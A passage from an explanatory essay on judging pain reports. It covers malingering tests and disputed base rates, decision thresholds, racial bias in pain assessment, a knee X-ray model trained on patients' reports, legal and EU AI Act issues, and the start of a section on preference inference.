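Newer software has the same difficulty. *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia program that measures facial muscle activity from video. Its developer, Cori Espelien, hopes it will help infants, people with dementia and patients on ventilators. In September 2026 she was still improving its accuracy and had not yet tested it in clinics. When she does, she'll be able to compare its output with pain ratings only from patients who can give them.

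Brain scans allow a similar step from adults to infants. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* first checked that a sharp mechanical stimulus produced the NPS and SIIPS1 patterns in adults. It also applied four control signatures, including ones for negative emotion and social rejection. It then looked for the patterns in infants. A match is some evidence that an infant's experience resembles an adult's, but this assumes that similar patterns go with similar feelings in a brain that is still developing. A missing match would be even harder to interpret, because the infant might feel no pain or might feel it through a different pattern of activity.

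Despite these weaknesses, clinicians are right to use observer scales and, once tested, facial software for people who can't report their pain. Without them, clinicians have to guess. For much of the twentieth century, doctors guessed that newborns felt little pain and operated on some of them with minimal anaesthesia. A flawed scale is much better than a guess if it prompts a nurse to look for a cause, or to try a painkiller and watch what happens.

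A signal can be good enough to use for an infant without being good enough to correct an adult's own rating. In the earlier worked example, the strong signal barely reduced the typical error once the person had given a rating. For someone who can't give one, the same signal would cut the typical error from 2 points to about 1.6.

The way these tools were validated supports the same conclusion. Where possible, researchers checked them against self-reports from people who could speak, then used them with people who couldn't.

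People can also move between these groups. Many people with mild or moderate dementia can say whether they are in pain, especially if the question is simple and about the present moment, so staff should ask before they use a checklist. A patient in intensive care might score 1 on the observation tool all morning, then come off the ventilator at noon and say that the pain has been a 7 since dawn. The low scores were the best evidence the nurses had until noon. After that, they should treat the pain as a 7 and consider whether sedation or weakness had kept the patient too still for the tool to detect it.

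## How often people feign pain, and how well tests detect it

The nurses had no reason to think the patient was lying about the pain rating of 7, but a doctor who examines someone for an insurer may have one, because the person could lose their payments if the pain turned out to be mild. Most research on feigned pain has studied people claiming compensation or disability benefits.

*Malingering in Forensic Disability-Related Assessments* (Young, 2015) describes a classification with four forms of malingering: fabricating symptoms, greatly exaggerating real ones, claiming that symptoms persist after they have cleared up, and blaming genuine symptoms on an event that didn't cause them. A driver who has had a bad back for years could honestly rate the pain 8 out of 10 and still malinger by telling an insurer that last month's crash caused it.

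### How assessors infer malingering

The strongest evidence comes from forced-choice tests, in which a person must pick one of two answers to each question, guessing if necessary. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that someone who truly can't remember or perceive the right answer will be right about half the time. On a test with 50 questions, they would get 15 or fewer right only about once in 300 attempts. A score that low suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them.

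Orthey and colleagues note that a substantial proportion of people who feign a problem avoid this mistake by deliberately answering at random, so their scores look like those of someone with a genuine impairment. Most assessors therefore use a higher pass mark on a task so easy that even people with brain damage usually do well. In the Medical Symptom Validity Test, for example, people see ten common word pairs twice, then have to recognise the words immediately and again ten minutes later. Anyone who scores below 85% fails. The higher pass mark catches more people who aren't trying, but a failing score of 80% is still well above chance, so it doesn't suggest that the person was avoiding the right answers.

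These tests also don't measure pain. A forced-choice question needs a right answer, and an assessor can't know how much someone's back hurts. Psychologists give pain patients memory tests because many also report poor memory and concentration, and because someone who fakes one problem may be faking another. In *The stigmatization of patients with chronic pain due to assessed exaggeration*, Clarke, Craig and colleagues (2025) point out that pain, medication and poor sleep can all impair thinking, and that even a deliberately faked memory problem doesn't establish that the pain is fake.

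Other tests use questions about symptoms. Some long personality questionnaires count how many genuine symptoms a person reports and treat an excessive number as suspicious, which risks penalising people who are very ill. The Personal Problems Questionnaire avoids this by including symptoms that its designers consider implausible in anyone, such as certain sounds affecting the person's memory or low mood affecting their hearing. Each of its three validity scales has 12 such items, scored 0 for "never", 1 for "sometimes" and 2 for "often". For most people, a total of 5 out of 24 on a scale counts as "likely noncredible", which a person can reach by answering "sometimes" to five items.

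Assessors also compare what people claim with what they do. Someone might say they can't bend, then pick up a dropped pen in the waiting room. Like the video of the lifted arm, this is better evidence about ability than about pain. According to Clarke and colleagues, physical tests of effort, such as repeated measurements of grip strength, can't reliably distinguish people who are trying their hardest from people who aren't.

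In 2005, Bianchini, Greve and Glynn combined several kinds of evidence into criteria for "malingered pain-related disability". Darzi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, summarise how researchers have applied them. The person must have an external incentive, such as a compensation claim, and must also meet one of these conditions:

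- They fail a test of effort on a memory task, and a questionnaire scale suggests that they are exaggerating.
- They score suspiciously low on both working memory and mental speed, and a questionnaire scale suggests that they are exaggerating.
- They fail a forced-choice memory test and score suspiciously low on both working memory and mental speed.
- They score significantly below chance on a forced-choice memory test.

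Someone could meet the third or fourth condition without anyone asking about their pain. Clarke and colleagues object to other items in the full criteria that concern pain, including pain that doesn't fit known patterns of physiology. They give the example of a patient with a small bulging disc in the neck who reports pain all over the body. In 2005 that might have looked like exaggeration, but it could be nociplastic pain, which doctors now recognise.

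None of these methods measures intent. A score far below chance is good evidence that someone deliberately gave wrong answers, but it doesn't show why. The criteria deal with motive by checking for an incentive, which everyone with a compensation claim has, including honest claimants. *Clinical and Conceptual Problems in the Attribution of Malingering in Forensic Evaluations* (Drob, Meehan and Waxman, 2009) describes a patient whose memory loss looked so obviously fake that staff labelled him a malingerer. Older hospital records then showed a history of paranoia. He was feigning, as the staff thought, but he did it to hide things from the doctors because he believed they were government spies.

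Researchers also have no ground truth for malingering. Patients know whether they are in pain, and most have no reason to hide it from a researcher, but people who are malingering are unlikely to admit it. Researchers often test their methods on volunteers told to fake an illness, who may behave quite differently from a claimant who could lose a house. They can instead sort real claimants using criteria like Bianchini's, but this assumes that the criteria work.

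### The dispute over the base rate

The figure psychologists quote most often for feigned pain comes from a survey of board-certified US neuropsychologists, *Base rates of malingering and symptom exaggeration* (Mittenberg, Patton and colleagues, 2002). The neuropsychologists reported on 33,531 cases they saw in a year and judged that 31% of the chronic pain claims involved probable malingering.

This measures what clinicians suspected. Young points out that the survey didn't define malingering or exaggeration, combined the two, and set no minimum for the severity of exaggeration. The rates also depended on who had referred the person for assessment. Drob and colleagues report that neuropsychologists in civil cases were more likely to suspect people referred by the defence. Defence lawyers may refer the most doubtful claims, or experts may tend to see what the lawyers who hire them want them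 to see.

In 2009, the neuropsychologist Glenn Larrabee and two colleagues proposed a higher figure of 40% plus or minus 10 for people assessed when they have something to gain. They relied partly on Larrabee's earlier review of 11 studies of mild head injury, in which an average of 40% of people had performed poorly in a way that suggested malingering. They thought it remarkable that studies in quite different settings kept producing rates of 40 to 50% or more.

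Young re-examined the studies behind such figures and separated "definite" malingering, which usually requires a below-chance score or equally strong evidence, from "probable" malingering, which requires weaker evidence.

| Sample | Probable or definite | Definite only |
|---|---|---|
| 508 people with chronic pain seeking compensation | 36% | 10% |
| 95 cases from Larrabee's own research | 43% | 25% |
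| 161 people claiming social security disability benefits | 39% | 15% |
| People reporting exposure to toxic substances | 40% | 7% |

Another sample included 1,209 people undergoing disability assessments, of whom only 19 (about 2%) met the criteria for definite malingering. Young concluded that 15%, plus or minus 15 percentage points, was a better estimate of the malingering rate than Larrabee's 40%.

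Most of the gap in the table comes from whether researchers count probable cases. Some other studies that Larrabee and his colleagues cited used an even looser standard. In one, 57% of people failed at least one of three tests. If each test wrongly fails 10% of honest people and the tests' errors are unrelated, about 27% of honest people will fail at least one (1 − 0.9³). A rate based on single failures could therefore be high even in a group with few malingerers.

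Forensic psychologists reasonably object that Young's strict count is likely to miss many people who feign, because it counts only definite cases. Below-chance scores are rare even among people who are feigning, since anyone who answers at random or gets only a few extra questions wrong will avoid them. Darzi and colleagues excluded studies that relied only on such scores, reasoning that these studies probably underestimate how common exaggeration is.

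Strict criteria may miss many malingerers, but not everyone in the probable category is necessarily malingering. Larrabee and his colleagues described their figure as the rate of "invalid neuropsychological data/probable malingering", and test results can be invalid because someone was exhausted, distracted or in pain. Young himself suggests that problematic cases of all kinds might exceed 40%. So the two sides disagree less about how many people produce doubtful results than about how many of those people are malingering.

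A later review by Young, *Invalid Response Set, Malingering, and Related Base Rate in Psychological Injury I*, addresses part of the forensic reply. It covers 70 studies of performance tests, which check effort, and seven of symptom tests, which check complaints. Young applied both strict criteria and looser ones, such as failing two or more tests. The lower estimate fitted better under both, with minor variations. The companion article, *Invalid Response Set, Malingering and Related Base Rate in Psychological Injury II*, tabulates 118 studies and reaches much the same conclusion. This is stronger evidence than the strict count alone, though an estimate of 15% plus or minus 15 is easy to fit, since it covers everything from no malingering to almost a third of claimants.

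Darzi and colleagues reached a higher figure. They pooled 44 North American studies of 9,794 people whom insurers, employers or other third parties had sent for an independent medical evaluation, and estimated that 35% exaggerated their symptoms (95% confidence interval 31 to 39%). Individual studies ranged from 17 to 67%. The researchers rated the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because nobody has formally validated any of the sets of criteria the studies used. They recommend the term "symptom exaggeration" instead of "malingering" because the latter implies intent.

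In their abstract, they go further and conclude that exaggeration "may occur in almost 50% of women". Their evidence is that the rate was 47% in studies where at least 40% of participants were women, and 31% in the others. But those studies included many men too, and the pooled figures don't show who was exaggerating. The two groups of studies may also have differed in their patients or their criteria. An assessor who started out more suspicious of women because of this result would be relying on a rate for women that nobody measured.

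Clarke and colleagues raise a more basic problem with the pain studies in the review. They say that all 11 came from the research group that had developed the criteria for malingered pain, and that almost all the patients came from one psychology practice in the south-eastern United States. Nearly all the patients had back or neck pain after an injury. Darzi and colleagues write that none of their studies had overlapping patients, but Clarke and colleagues found that two, published in 2010 and 2014, drew on the same 772 referrals to that practice between 1998 and 2003. The first used 612 patients and the second 328, or 940 in total, so if both drew only on those referrals, at least 168 people must have been in both.

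This means that the 11 studies provide much less independent evidence than they seem to, though it doesn't show that the rate is wrong. For chronic pain, the best-documented figures may still be those for the 508 claimants in Young's table, of whom 10% met the strict criteria and 36% met the strict or the looser ones. Even these figures cover only people who had been referred for lengthy psychological testing. Clarke and colleagues prefer an older review by Fishbain and colleagues, which suggested that malingering may occur in up to 10% of patients with chronic pain, but that review also found no reliable way to detect it. Both 15% and 40% are reasonable to try in a calculation about compensation claims, but neither is a measured rate of faked pain.

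### Implausible symptoms without an obvious motive

Implausible complaints can be common among ordinary patients, which suggests that financial incentives don't explain most of them. Smith, Monaci and van den Broek (2025), in *Noncredible Complaints and Symptom Validity in Patients With Chronic Pain*, gave the Personal Problems Questionnaire to patients at a British hospital pain clinic and a pain management programme. Of the 75 patients they analysed, about a third were receiving disability benefits and only a handful were involved in litigation. Yet 35.6% endorsed enough implausible physical complaints to count as likely noncredible. The figure was 33.3% for emotional complaints and 19.2% for cognitive ones, such as memory problems.

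People who reported more severe pain were more likely to endorse implausible physical symptoms. Each extra point on a 33-point scale of how the pain felt raised the odds by 12%, so eight extra points meant about two and a half times the odds (1.12⁸). Incentives mattered less. Among patients with benefits or a legal case, 44% endorsed implausible physical complaints, compared with 30% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For cognitive and emotional complaints, the difference was statistically significant until Smith and colleagues accounted for pain severity.

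The study was too small to show that money plays no part. After the adjustment, people with benefits or a legal case still had an estimated 2.8 times the odds of implausible cognitive complaints, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 11.6, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one. The adjustment also relied on self-reported pain severity. Someone who exaggerated to protect their benefits would probably exaggerate their pain as well as their other symptoms, so controlling for reported pain could remove the effect the researchers were looking for.

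The study does show that many people endorse strange symptoms when they have no obvious financial reason to. Smith and colleagues mention possible explanations, including inattention, emotional distress and a general tendency to report problems. Some patients may also overstate their symptoms because they expect doctors to doubt them. Clarke and colleagues call this "validation distress", and it could affect people who have nothing to gain except being believed.

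Patients in the study also took the Medical Symptom Validity Test, a memory test, and the two tests mostly flagged different people. Of the 26 patients with implausible physical complaints, only five failed the memory test. Among the 72 patients with both results, 36% had implausible physical complaints and 10% failed the memory test, so a clinic that used only one test to estimate how many patients were malingering could have got either figure.

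### What a failed test means

Designers of validity tests usually set the pass mark so that about 90% of honest patients pass, and accept that many malingerers will pass too. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 50%. The table shows the expected results at three base rates of malingering: Larrabee's estimate, Young's, and a much lower one for people with little to gain.

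| Base rate | Malingerers who fail | Honest people who fail | Share of those failing who are malingering | Share of those passing who are malingering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 77% | 27% |
| 15% | 75 of 150 | 85 of 850 | 47% | 9% |
| 2% | 10 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 9% | 1% |

If 40% of the people tested were malingering, an assessor who accused everyone who failed the test would be right about three times in four. At 15%, the assessor would be wrong slightly more often than right. At 2%, more than nine in ten of the people accused would be honest. Whether a failed test makes malingering more likely than not therefore depends on the base rate, which Larrabee and Young dispute.

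A better test helps, but many of its positive results can still be wrong. Drob and colleagues give the example of a test that correctly classifies 90% of malingerers and 90% of everyone else, which they say no existing method achieves. If 10% of the people tested were malingering, half of those the test identified as malingerers would be genuinely ill.

Requiring people to fail two tests, as parts of Bianchini's criteria do, helps more. If two tests with the accuracy in the table made unrelated errors, only 1% of honest people would fail both. At a base rate of 15%, the positive predictive value would rise from 47% to 82%, although three-quarters of malingerers would pass at least one test and go undetected. At a base rate of 2%, the positive predictive value would still be only 34%. But the errors are probably related. In Smith's study, most patients who endorsed implausible complaints in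 one area did so in at least one other, and severe pain or distress could make an honest person fail several tests. Two failures would then be weaker evidence than these calculations suggest.

How often an assistant's users feign pain depends on what they could gain by it. If the user in the opening case tells an assistant about their back to find out whether to rest or exercise, falsely rating the pain an 8 earns them no money and may get them bad advice. For a rough comparison, neuropsychologists surveyed by Mittenberg and colleagues suspected malingering or exaggeration in 8% of their medical cases and about 30% of their personal injury and disability cases. If 8% of people were malingering, only 30% of those who failed the test in the table would be malingerers. Some of the medical patients will have wanted time off or medication, so the rate is probably lower among users who only want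 advice. The 2% in the table is an assumption, but it seems a more sensible starting point for these users than a figure from compensation claims.

When deception is that unlikely to begin with, a report of 8 should be taken more or less at face value. In the earlier model of a speaker who might be strategic, a 1% chance of deception lowered the pain estimate by only about a tenth of a point.

The assistant would need a different estimate of the rate of feigning if it could approve sick leave, release a prescription or send its records to an insurer, because a false pain score of 8 might then be worth money to some users. Drob and colleagues stress that malingering depends on circumstances and isn't a lasting trait, so a person who had answered honestly might stop doing so once a claim depended on the answer. The assistant's developers would have to estimate the rate for that use, and they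 would cause some of the dishonesty themselves by rewarding high scores.

### Spotting fakers by eye and by machine

The evidence suggests that clinicians can't reliably tell when a patient is faking, though many believe they can. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* (Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which six actors went to a treatment centre and pretended to have post-traumatic stress disorder. The clinicians didn't notice. When the researchers told them that some of their patients were faking, they accused half of the actors and 57% of the genuine patients, though with only six actors this difference could be due to chance.

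Professionals do a little better in larger studies of lie detection. Drob and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which psychologists were right 62% of the time and students 54%, in tasks where guessing would usually be right half the time. It also found that people's confidence in their judgements had little to do with their accuracy.

Clinicians may also keep suspecting that someone is feigning after test results suggest otherwise. Niesten and colleagues gave 42 psychologists and psychiatrists a written case about an asylum seeker who reported migraine-like headaches and intrusive memories. He had a criminal record and might soon have to leave the country, details that fit a common stereotype of a malingerer. The clinicians then learned that he had passed two validity tests. At the base rates usually quoted, passing just one of them meant at least an 85% chance that he wasn't feigning.

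The experts' average suspicion score stayed close to 50 out of 100 throughout. That score is hard to interpret because the researchers averaged how likely the experts thought feigning was with how confident they were, so an expert who became more certain that the man was honest could have ended up with the same score. A more informative measure is whether the experts would have mentioned possible feigning in a report. Averaged over the stages of the case, 48% of the forensic experts and 25% of the clinical ones would have done so. Teaching psychology students beforehand what a passed test means made little difference to their judgements.

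Other methods of assessing pain do somewhat better than guessing. *Detection of Feigned Impairment of the Shoulder Due to External Incentives*, a 2026 review, reports that drawings on which patients shade where they hurt distinguish malingered from genuine pain with about 69% accuracy. A short pain questionnaire had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.84. The review advises against relying on drawings alone. Unusual shading can also reflect genuine pain in unusual places.

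Software can be better than people at telling real pain from faked pain in facial expressions. Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues filmed 25 volunteers twice for *Automatic Decoding of Facial Movements Reveals Deceptive Pain Expressions* (2014), once with an arm in painfully cold water and once with it in lukewarm water while they pretended to be in pain. Untrained observers could tell real from fake about 52% of the time, and training raised this only to about 55%. Software that tracked the movements of facial muscles was right 85% of the time. The most useful clue was the mouth, which volunteers opened at more regular intervals, and for more similar lengths of time, when they were faking.

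This result is impressive, and it is plausible that a program could detect a difference in timing that people miss. But with only 50 videos, the software's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. The volunteers had nothing at stake, and they were imitating a sudden, sharp pain. Half of the videos showed faked pain, so 85% accuracy would be less useful among people who rarely fake. If 20 people in 1,000 were faking, and the software were right about 85% of fakers and 85% of everyone else, it would flag 17 fakers and 147 honest people, so only about one in ten of those flagged would be faking.

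The experiment also compared people in pain with people who weren't, whereas many malingerers exaggerate real pain. A claimant with a sore back who exaggerates a wince might show both genuine and deliberate movements, and the study didn't test whether software could separate them. Such software also couldn't assess the user in the opening case, who typed an 8 without making any facial expression.

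## Who is harmed when a report is believed or overruled in error

Nobody can reliably tell a false 8 from a true one, so people have to decide whether to act on the rating while they are still unsure. They may act on a false report, at a cost F, or ignore a true one, at a cost M. If p is the chance that the report is true, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the better choice when:

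p > F / (F + M)

If leaving real pain untreated is five times as bad as treating pain that isn't there, a doctor should treat the pain whenever the chance that the report is true is greater than one in six. A doctor who thought a report had only a 20% chance of being true should therefore still treat it.

The threshold depends on the action. The costs below are only illustrative.

| Action | Cost of acting on a false report | Cost of ignoring a true report | Threshold |
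|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing long-term opioids for back pain | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Paying a disability benefit | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Advising an hour's rest | 1 | 4 | 20% |

An opioid prescription can be a mistake even when the patient's report of pain is true. Krebs and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 240 patients with chronic back, hip or knee pain to opioids or other painkillers. After a year, the opioid group functioned no better and reported slightly more pain. So p has to be the chance that both the report is true and the drug would help. If the report is 97% likely to be true but the drug has only a one-in-three chance of helping, p is about 32%, and the doctor can refuse the prescription without doubting the patient.

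Whether to make the disability payment could depend on the disputed base rate of malingering. Suppose a claimant fails the validity test from the earlier example. If 15% of claimants malinger, this one still has a 53% chance of being honest, well above the 25% threshold for payment. If 40% malinger, the chance is 23%, just below the threshold. A claimant who is honest about their pain may still be able to work. Paying everyone above the threshold might also lead more people to make false claims, so F should include that effect.

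The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. An insurer that considered only its own money might treat a wrongful refusal as a tenth as costly as a wrongful payment, which would raise the threshold to 91%. The claimant would bear nearly all the harm from the higher threshold and could lose their home.

Advice to rest for an hour is the easiest case. In the earlier model with a 1% starting chance of deception, an 8 has about a 97% chance of being sincere, and a calm pulse would hardly change that. A signal that can't move p across the threshold isn't worth checking. But advice to spend a week in bed could harm even a user whose 8 was true, because doctors generally advise people with ordinary back pain to keep moving.

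### Whose pain observers underestimate

The rule doesn't help a patient whose doctor underestimates their pain from the start. Seers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 80 studies that compared patients' pain ratings with health professionals' estimates. In most of them, the professionals' estimates were lower.

Some of that gap could be reasonable. In the worked example, the assistant adjusted an 8 to 7.4 because the group's average was 5. But a doctor who adjusts every rating towards the same average will underestimate pain most in the groups whose average pain is highest.

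This could explain part of a difference reported by Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*. They cite a study in which physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of others, and they note that Black patients tend to report more pain. Unequal treatment is harder to explain this way. In another study they cite, 57% of Black emergency patients with a broken limb received painkillers, compared with 74% of white patients, although both groups reported similar pain. A study of nearly a million children with appendicitis also found that Black children with severe pain were less likely to receive opioids, the appropriate treatment.

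One possible reason is that people expect some groups to feel less pain. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that both white and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain than white people. The paper's later experiments suggested that this assumption came from beliefs about status and hardship, not from race itself. Observers can also believe that a group exaggerates. Some German clinicians use the disparaging label "Morbus Mediterraneus" for patients of southern European or Middle Eastern origin whom they suspect of exaggerating their pain. A doctor with either belief would discount a pain rating of 8, and this testimonial injustice can lead to undertreatment.

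Hoffman and colleagues tested whether false beliefs about biology were linked to such judgements. They gave 222 white medical students and residents (doctors in training) two written cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone, in which names and a stated race identified one patient as Black and the other as white. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a drug. The study counted a narcotic as accurate because at least eight of ten experienced physicians had recommended one for each case. The trainees also judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of them false, such as that Black people have thicker skin.

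About half of the trainees rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. Those with many false beliefs (one standard deviation above the average) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's and were about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend accurate treatment for the Black patient. Those with few false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and were equally likely to recommend accurate treatment for both patients.

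The trainees as a whole therefore showed no significant bias against the Black patient. The evidence of bias is the link with false beliefs, which arose mainly because trainees with more false beliefs rated the white patient's pain higher. The study used written cases, so it can't show how these trainees would treat a patient in person.

Hoffman and colleagues had found a similar link among 92 white adults online. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated that experiment with 503 people, and FORRT's public atlas of replications lists the outcome as a failure. Holzmeister and colleagues caution that they tested only one finding from each paper. Their result is a reason to be less confident that false beliefs about biology explain much, though it doesn't refute the study of trainees.

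The evidence of unequal treatment doesn't depend on that explanation. Justman (2025), in *Theory vs. Evidence*, accepts that racial disparities in care are well documented but considers their causes much less clear. The disparities can also involve which painkillers patients receive, not just too few opioids. *Morbus Mediterraneus and its impact on medical care in Germany* describes US research in which Black patients were 74% more likely than white patients to receive only opioids after surgery. White patients more often received a combination of painkillers, which tends to control pain better.

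*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) warns that language models can pick up such patterns too. If developers train an assistant to predict what doctors thought or prescribed, it will learn the doctors' mistakes along with their skill.

### A model trained on patients' reports

Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) showed how much the choice of training target can matter. They studied knee osteoarthritis, which radiologists commonly grade from X-rays on a five-level scale developed decades earlier in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade doesn't reflect a source of pain inside the knee.

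A model trained only to reproduce the radiologists' grades would not have helped decide between these. It would have learned to ignore any feature the radiologists didn't count, because using one could only make its predictions of the grade worse. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network mainly to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee. The network also learned to predict the standard grade and other X-ray findings, but it could use any other visible feature that tended to go with pain.

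The data came from 4,172 people who had the disease or were at high risk of it, and the researchers tested the network on patients who weren't in its training data. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Adjusting for the standard grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. When the researchers trained the network without any Black patients, it accounted for only about half as much of the gap.

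According to slides from the National Academies, every hospital has X-rays paired with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' own pain ratings are much harder to find.

The slides also conclude too quickly that if a knee image predicts pain, the pain is in the knee, because an X-ray can contain other information. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) used images from the same collection and found that a network could identify, with over 95% accuracy, which clinic had taken an X-ray. Dartmouth Health reports that similar models could predict with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. If patients at some clinics had more pain, a network could predict pain partly by recognising the clinic.

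Pierson and colleagues looked for such shortcuts and found no sign that their network relied on one clinic's images. It also predicted pain better than the standard grade, even within racial groups. These checks are good evidence that it detected something relevant in the knee. But the researchers couldn't say which features it used, so they couldn't show that a surgeon could repair the damage. Using the network's predictions instead of the grade would have raised the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement from 11% to 22%. Whether those operations would have relieved the pain is unknown.

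The study is still a strong reason to train models on self-reports, because the patients' reports revealed a weakness in the standard grade. A doctor who trusted that grade over the patient would have wrongly attributed some of this pain to stress or exaggeration.

However, the network would be a poor way to check any single patient's report. It explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the standard grade. Guessing the average score for everyone would typically be off by about 16 points, and using the network would reduce that error only to about 15. The network could reveal a pattern across thousands of knees, but it could not establish that one patient had less pain than they reported.

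### People who say they are well when they are not

People also hide pain and illness. McCrea and colleagues (2004) surveyed 1,532 American high-school football players and found that fewer than half of those who had a concussion that season had reported it. Two-thirds of the players who kept quiet hadn't thought the injury was serious enough to report, and 41% hadn't wanted to miss a game. Some of them were misleading their coaches, but others had misjudged their own condition.

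Fear of losing work can have the same effect. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 pilots, William Hoffman and colleagues found that 56% had at some point avoided health care because they worried about losing their medical certificate. Pilots with such worries may have been more willing to answer, so the true share could be lower.

Stoicism and habit affect what people show as well as what they say. *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* (2024) describes a tendency among East Asians to express pain openly only when it becomes unbearable. A person with that habit might say "I'm fine" with a neutral face, and camera footage would seem to confirm the false report.

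Some people argue that an assistant should trust a signal more readily when it raises concern than when it lowers it. The arithmetic supports a version of this. Suppose a user says they feel fine, but a sensor flags a dangerous condition that 1% of such users have. If the sensor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the chance that the user has the condition rises to about 7%. That easily justifies asking the user a question, which takes little effort, but not sending an ambulance if the threshold for that is one in six (about 17%).

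Suppose another user reports severe pain, and the report is 97% likely to be true. A pain test with the same sensitivity and specificity comes back negative. The chance that the pain is severe falls to about 88%, still far above one in six, so the assistant should act on the report. It has treated both signals as equally good evidence, but only the first changes what it does. Asking takes little effort and a missed danger could be serious, while the negative pain test is too weak to outweigh a report that was very likely to be true.

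A false alarm from a sensor can lead to needless tests, and if it reaches an airline, it can stop a healthy pilot from working. Pilots who feared this might leave their watches at home, and then nobody would receive the true alarms either. The assistant should tell the user what the sensor found and ask about it. Informing an employer or cancelling the user's plans overrules the user, so it needs much stronger evidence. That evidence could exist in an emergency, for example if the user stopped responding.

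### Courts, insurers and regulators

Courts and insurers can do more damage than a doctor who doubts one patient, because they may apply the same mistaken test to thousands of claims. In 2015, a US state trial court admitted testimony based on functional MRI as evidence of someone's pain. The court didn't publish its judgement, so the case set no precedent, but it helped prompt the IASP task force that reported in 2017.

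The task force concluded that using brain scans as a "pain lie detector", to support or challenge someone's account of chronic pain, was not yet justified. It said researchers would first have to establish a test's sensitivity, specificity and predictive value for individuals, and show that it worked in the kind of patient and with the kind of scanner involved. They would also need controls to detect deception, such as a claimant deliberately hurting themselves in the scanner. None of the brain measures described earlier meets these conditions for a claimant with back pain.

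Even if a court allowed scans only when they supported a claimant, other claimants could be harmed. The task force warned that once a test exists, judges and jurors may expect to see it in every case and think less of people who don't have one. If most successful claimants brought a scan, someone who couldn't afford one, or whose scan looked normal, would be at a disadvantage even if nobody mentioned that it was missing.

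In IASP's *Is finding a pukka neurosignature for pain*, pain researchers Carolyn Berryman and Flavia Di Pietro object that the task force still conceded too much by suggesting that scans could be particularly valuable when a patient's words and behaviour conflict. They point out that doctors once used X-rays to decide whether someone's back really hurt, and fear that doctors will use brain scans the same way. The knee study supports that fear. They also hold that nobody should doubt a patient's report of pain, but the history of X-rays supports only the weaker claim that a poor test shouldn't settle such doubts.

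Under US disability law, a person's statement about pain can't prove disability on its own. Applicants must also have a medically established condition that could reasonably cause the pain. Once they have shown this, the Social Security Administration's rules forbid officials to reject what they say about how severe the pain is solely because test results don't support it. Officials can still count a normal scan against an applicant.

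Forbes reported in 2014 that a Calgary law firm planned to use a client's Fitbit data in an injury claim to show that an accident had left her less active than people of her age and profession. She may always have walked less than average, so her own step counts from before the accident would be much better evidence. An insurer could use the same kind of data against an active claimant, who might be walking despite pain.

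Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission interpreted the exceptions narrowly, so employers can't rely on them to monitor general stress or detect burnout.

Pain and fatigue fall outside the ban. A recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law, classes them as physical states, not emotions. It gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Monitoring fatigue is easy to defend, because other people may die if a tired driver who claims to feel fine is believed. Monitoring pain is harder to defend. The ban would normally stop an employer from using a camera to infer anger from workers' faces, but it doesn't cover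 using one to infer back pain. Data protection law would still restrict that use.

The line between pain and emotion is also hard to apply. IASP defines pain as partly an emotional experience, and both fear and pain affect sweating and pulse. A product sold as a pain detector could be detecting an employee's fear of their manager.

The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A pain detector used to assess disability claims could fall under these rules even though it doesn't count as emotion recognition. Its provider would then have to meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not suspend the ban on inferring emotions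 at work.

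## How preference-inference methods weigh words against behaviour

Regulators can restrict which signals a developer collects, but the developer still has to decide what an assistant should conclude from the permitted signals. Machine-learning researchers have worked on the general version of this problem, called preference inference, for more than 25 years.

### Inferring goals from actions

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system learns by trial and error to get high scores. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's actions and looks for a reward function under which those actions would make sense. If a driver always slows down near schools, the system can infer that the driver cares more about safety there than about speed. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000.

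In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extended the idea from demonstrations to many other kinds of human behaviour by treating each as a choice from a set of options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. Someone who tells a robot not to go into the water could have told it to stay still, so the robot shouldn't conclude that it must not move. Even an untrodden carpet is evidence, because people must have chosen to walk round it.

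To use a choice as evidence, the system needs to know what the options were and which robot behaviour each one stands for. It also needs a model of how people choose:

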